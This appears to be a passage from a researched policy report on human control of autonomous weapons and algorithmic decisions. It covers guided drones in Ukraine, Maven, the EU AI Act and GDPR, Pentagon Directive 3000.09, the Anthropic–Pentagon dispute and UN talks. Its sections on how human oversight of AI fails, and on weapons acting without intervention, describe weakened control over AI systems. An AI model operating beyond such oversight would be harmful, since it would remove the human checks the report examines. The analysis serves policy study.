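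These weapons make a good case for autonomy at sea, where there are few bystanders and few other things look like an incoming missile. The Patriot was also a defensive weapon with an automatic mode, but it worked much less safely in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Being defensive is therefore a poor guide to whether a weapon can safely fire by itself. The number of nearby objects that could be mistaken for the target seems to matter more.

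### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

Ukrainian troops steer small explosive drones by video, but Russian jamming often cuts the link as a drone nears its target. Manufacturers have responded with software that guides the drone over the last stretch. The operator picks a target on the screen and locks on, and the drone follows the target's image by itself, even if it loses contact.

A person chooses the target and the drone carries out the attack. Once the link is lost, the operator can't call the drone back if a civilian walks into view. The period without control usually lasts only seconds, so the drone has much less autonomy than one that searches an area and picks its own targets.

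The most widely quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. She writes that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The lower figure is plausible, since researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in 2025 that 60–80 per cent of Ukraine's piloted drones fail to reach their targets. The higher figure is harder to trust because nobody has published a trial comparing both kinds of drone against similar targets under similar jamming, and the companies and units that supply such numbers want the technology to succeed.

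Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, is less enthusiastic about automatic targeting, a more ambitious kind of autonomy. He told Livingstone that it captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is consistent with Bondar's account, since following a tank that a person has pointed out is easier than finding one under a net. Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone makers Livingstone interviewed say they leave the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk also wants to reduce the operator's role over time, so his caution may be based more on the limits of today's software than on principle.

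### Why a hit rate can't settle it

A hit rate measures how often a weapon reaches its intended target, regardless of whether that target should have been chosen. The Tomahawks at Minab count as hits by this measure because they struck the building they were sent to hit.

Suppose that operators wrongly pick a civilian target 4 per cent of the time, and that an army wants to hit 72 military targets. Using rates in the range that Bondar gives:

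| | Piloted to the end | Self-guiding at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 15% | 75% |
| Drones needed | 500 | 100 |
| Military targets hit | 72 | 72 |
| Civilian targets hit by mistake | 3 | 3 |
| Drones that miss | 425 | 25 |

Better guidance prevents 400 misses, some of which might have landed on a house, but it does not prevent the three attacks on the wrong target. If the army launches 500 of the better drones because they work so well, it hits 15 civilian targets instead of three. Software that chose the targets itself might raise or lower the share of hits on the wrong target, now 4 per cent, but the hit rate would not measure that change.

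To find out which arrangement is safer for civilians, we would need to know how many strikes were made under human approval and under autonomy, and how many civilians each killed and injured. No public data set has this. Even complete data could be misleading, because armies use the two arrangements in different places. A Phalanx firing over open water will harm fewer civilians per shot than an air force bombing a city, whether or not a person approves each strike. Researchers would have to compare strikes with similar targets, weapons and surroundings, and also count the attacks that people called off.

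The closest public figures measure object recognition, not harm. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as poor weather. Maven has changed a great deal since those figures were collected. They also don't cover analysts working with Maven, which is how the military uses it.

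To collect better data, armed forces would have to investigate what their strikes did. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same mistakes faster. Before Minab, the Pentagon cut some of the staff who might have done these assessments.

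## What laws, military doctrine and opinion surveys ask of human control

Laws and opinion polls show what institutions and people will accept, but they are not evidence of safety. In a 2025 survby the motoring organisation AAA, only 13 per cent of American drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car, yet Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Lawmakers can also misjudge risk, but their rules determine which arrangements a bank or an army may use, and sometimes whether the person in charge gets enough time and information to do the job.

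### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has some of the most detailed civilian rules on human oversight. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that organisations use for hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

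- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of this generally requires a human in the loop. A system could decide thousands of cases by itself while someone monitors it and can stop it, if that is enough oversight for the risk involved. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European or national law can waive this requirement for police and border officials.

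Requiring a second person to confirm a match helps less than it seems to. If two people had to confirm each match independently, and both were as accurate as Edakoth's volunteers at the strictest setting, they would let through only about 4 per cent of false matches but reject about 55 per cent of true ones. Trained staff should do better. But two people comparing the same similar faces are likely to make the same mistake, so the 4 per cent is too optimistic.

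Article 14 mostly lists what overseers should be able to do. It doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, and being aware of automation bias doesn't make someone immune to it. A company could meet each item on the list and still have reviewers who add more errors than they remove.

No one will be able to measure the results for some time. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

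### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to forbidding full autonomy. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as when a bank refuses a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human review and contest the decision.

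A bank could easily evade Article 22 if an employee only had to click "approve". European data protection regulators therefore say that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. So a company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a person make the formal decision.

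The article restricts a program that makes fewer mistakes than any loan officer just as much as one that makes more. This is hard to defend as a safety rule, but it makes sense if people are entitled to an explanation and a hearing even when the decision is correct.

### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

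1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. Research suggests that people can't do this reliably, because they follow bad advice and reject good advice.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection.
4. It still makes the algorithm look acceptable, and it moves the blame for mistakes from those who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it.

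Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before agencies went ahead.

One could reply that the second premise is too general. The child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County corrected many faulty scores because they could look up families' records themselves. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and others, argues that to do this, overseers need the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own behaviour and the right intentions. If that is correct, legislators could repair a weak mandate by requiring these conditions.

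Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one of the jobs a person may have. Someone may also be there to explain a decision, treat people with respect, slow the process down or take responsibility. A benefits officer who never corrects the software might still do some of these jobs well. But that wouldn't justify a government's claim that the officer is a safeguard against errors.

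Green's critique is strongest against rules that require only a person's presence. Article 14 requires more, but it would be stronger if it also required evidence that oversight works, as Green demands. An agency could collect that evidence by planting known errors and checking whether overseers catch them.

### The Pentagon's three categories

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out in its current published version. It distinguishes three categories, although the second is formally part of the third:

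| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator selects a target or a specific group of targets | A drone that follows a tank its operator has locked on to |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can intervene and stop it | A ship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode |
| Autonomous | The weapon, with no further intervention after activation | A drone that searches an area for tanks |

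Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the first category roughly to a human in the loop and the second to a human on the loop. The match is imperfect because a homing missile can count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back.

The boundary is even less clear for groups of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it isn't clear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one. At 30 km/h, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where the scouts saw it, an area of about 314 square kilometres, so the commander's original choice would be a poor guide to what the drones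 might find there.

A weapon's category can also depend on orders rather than engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since it can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator had to approve each attack, Just Security reports. An army could remove that restriction by changing a procedure.

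### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, because people can exercise that judgment when they plan an attack and set its limits. The directive also includes a process for approving weapons that select their own targets.

Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before troops receive it. Among other things, they verify that it:

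- will finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for more input
- takes account of the risk to people and things that aren't targets
- has passed realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do to it
- has had a legal review.

The first requirement is that autonomy be bounded. But the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the whole review if there is an urgent military need.

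Weapons exempt from this review include operator-supervised ones that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The Phalanx and a Patriot battery guarding a base against missiles both seem to qualify. The restriction to equipment applies to the intended target, so it would not have protected the pilots whose aircraft the Patriots mistook for missiles. Exempt weapons still have to pass the military's ordinary tests.

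The directive excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so it may barely apply to planning software such as Maven, which ranked targets before the Minab strike. Just Security expects more of the autonomy in warfare to lie in such networks than in any single weapon, which would mean the definitions focus on the wrong thing.

American diplomats said in 2016 that the word "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and where it operates. This flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a city bombing campaign shouldn't have the same rule, but it also makes violations difficult to show.

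Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive doesn't require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can operate without a human in the loop.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

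In February 2026, a contract dispute made these definitions a public issue. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the company thought the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

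The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans to use Claude in the two ways Anthropic objected to, and that a supplier shouldn't have a say in military operations. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should decide on future weapons than about present ones.

Anthropic's first reason would no longer apply once a model was reliable enough, but its second could apply even to a perfect machine, as the dignity argument does. The term "fully autonomous" is also ambiguous. Under the directive's definitions, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, but few people would object to it for the same reasons they would object to a drone that hunts for people.

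The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while that case continued. The court thought the government's interest in managing its AI supply during a war outweighed the company's financial losses. Both rulings were interim, and neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

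### New doctrine and an order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to the Bloomberg report, the new text describes a shift from systems in which a human starts an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. The text reportedly adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

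The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It says that AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and needs clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide them. The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, but the doctrine also describes a possible future, and it doesn't by itself approve any weapon.

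In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by early September. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese news agency report based on the *Washington Post*. On 30 September, the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Straits Times).

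Democratic senators worry that the revision will weaken human control. Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz led the work on the 2023 directive and later studied automation bias with Kahn. He is less concerned about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thinks Congress should require by law that humans make decisions about the use of force.

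The Senate Armed Services Committee moved in that direction in June. Its draft defence bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would write the directive's review process into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop it.
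- The system must have fail-safes that allow manual control.
- It must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI must not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft also supports autonomy, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS complains that it doesn't explain what human judgment would look like, and operators could indeed have all these controls and still have only 20 seconds per target. But the requirement to be able to stop a weapon might be stricter than it looks. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive an order to stop, so lawyers would have to decide whether an automatic fail-safe met the requirement.

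The proposal to keep records of near misses may be the most useful one for future research, because the records could include successful interventions, which accident investigations leave out. The committee also gives the Pentagon's testing office an important role, but the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

### The Geneva talks

International negotiators have a similar argument about words. Most campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, but no treaty defines it. The United States prefers "judgment". An artillery crew exercises judgment when it chooses a target but can't control the shell in flight. So a state that accepts a duty of judgment can still build weapons that nobody can stop, whereas a duty of control might rule some of them out.

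The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In September 2026 an expert group approved a non-binding text that could form the basis of a treaty. Tan reports that on the last day American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted, including requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that humans review targets identified by AI. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* notes that the text still recognises human control and judgment as necessary for complying with the laws of war.

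In November the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with it. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it weakened:

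| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold writes for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and his account of Russia's objections relies partly on what delegates said in private. The conference's president confirmed the central point when he told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

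The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports. A binding instrument is still possible, as the United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said, but any state that blocked binding rules in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

The United States holds that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so guidelines would be enough. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that Russia, India and Turkey support this position. States agree that these laws apply, but while they require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, they don't specify how large an area a weapon may search, or for how long. The ICRC thinks strict limits follow from the existing duties.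 If the United States agreed, it would have little reason to object to writing those limits down, so its opposition suggests that it reads the duties more loosely or wants to keep its options open.

The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its president made the case for such rules to the UN Security Council on 24 November (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Human Rights Watch and other campaigners had wanted a treaty within a year.

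Supporters of a treaty cite different counts of the states on their side. Politis gives 76 in September, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 during the November conference. The highest count, 163, is the number of states that voted in October for a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. These figures don't show a simple rise in support, because the committee includes all 193 UN members and voting for a resolution is a smaller commitment than accepting a treaty.

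These states could negotiate in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Governments also negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty outside the weapons convention. The United States and Russia never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage their use, but it would probably not bind the countries building the most of them.

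### What surveys find

Campaigners also cite public opinion. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries about the use of autonomous weapons in war. 62 per cent opposed it and 21 per cent were in favour. The question described weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention", and contrasted them with drones that people control. It didn't mention whether autonomous weapons would make more or fewer mistakes, or whether an enemy had them.

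Survey answers about autonomous weapons depend on the circumstances described in the question. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments on Americans. Respondents were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops. Neither result is evidence of whether the weapons are safe for civilians.

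In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that attitudes to autonomous weapons in a large sample of Americans depended strongly on whether people thought the weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. They found more limited evidence that dignity mattered. Many opponents may therefore object because they expect more errors rather than on principle, so better evidence about errors could strengthen or weaken their opposition.

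In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that participants disliked letting machines make driving, legal, medical and military decisions, even when the outcome was good. Limiting the machine to giving advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce this aversion, which may partly explain why companies like the word "augmented".

In medicine, people's answers depend heavily on the task. The Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults in December 2022 about AI in their own care:

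| Use of AI | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Screening them for skin cancer | 65% want it | — |
| Robots that assist in their surgery | 40% want it | 59% |
| Their doctor relying on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment | 39% comfortable | 60% |
| Helping to choose their pain treatment after surgery | 31% want it | 67% |

A newspaper could use this survey to report accurately either that most Americans want medical AI or that most are uneasy with it. The word "relying" in the third question may also have put people off, because it leaves open whether the doctor still checks the result. In the same survey, 40 per cent expected doctors to make fewer mistakes with AI, and 27 per cent expected them to make more. Pew asked these questions just after ChatGPT appeared, so views may have changed since.

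The American Medical Association surveyed 1,183 physicians in late 2024, and 66 per cent said they used some form of AI in their work, up from 38 per cent a year earlier. Most such uses involve tasks like writing notes, so the rise doesn't show that doctors would let a program choose a treatment. In the same survey, 47 per cent ranked increased oversight as the most important regulatory step for raising their trust in AI tools. "Oversight" could mean a regulator testing the software or a doctor approving each result, and doctors who want the first may not want the second.

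In a survey published in 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, found that officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges were wary of AI-enabled weapons but still tended to favour adopting them. He and his colleagues call this a "trust paradox", and they found it among the American public as well. This can be rational, since an officer may doubt a weapon and still fear facing an enemy who has it.
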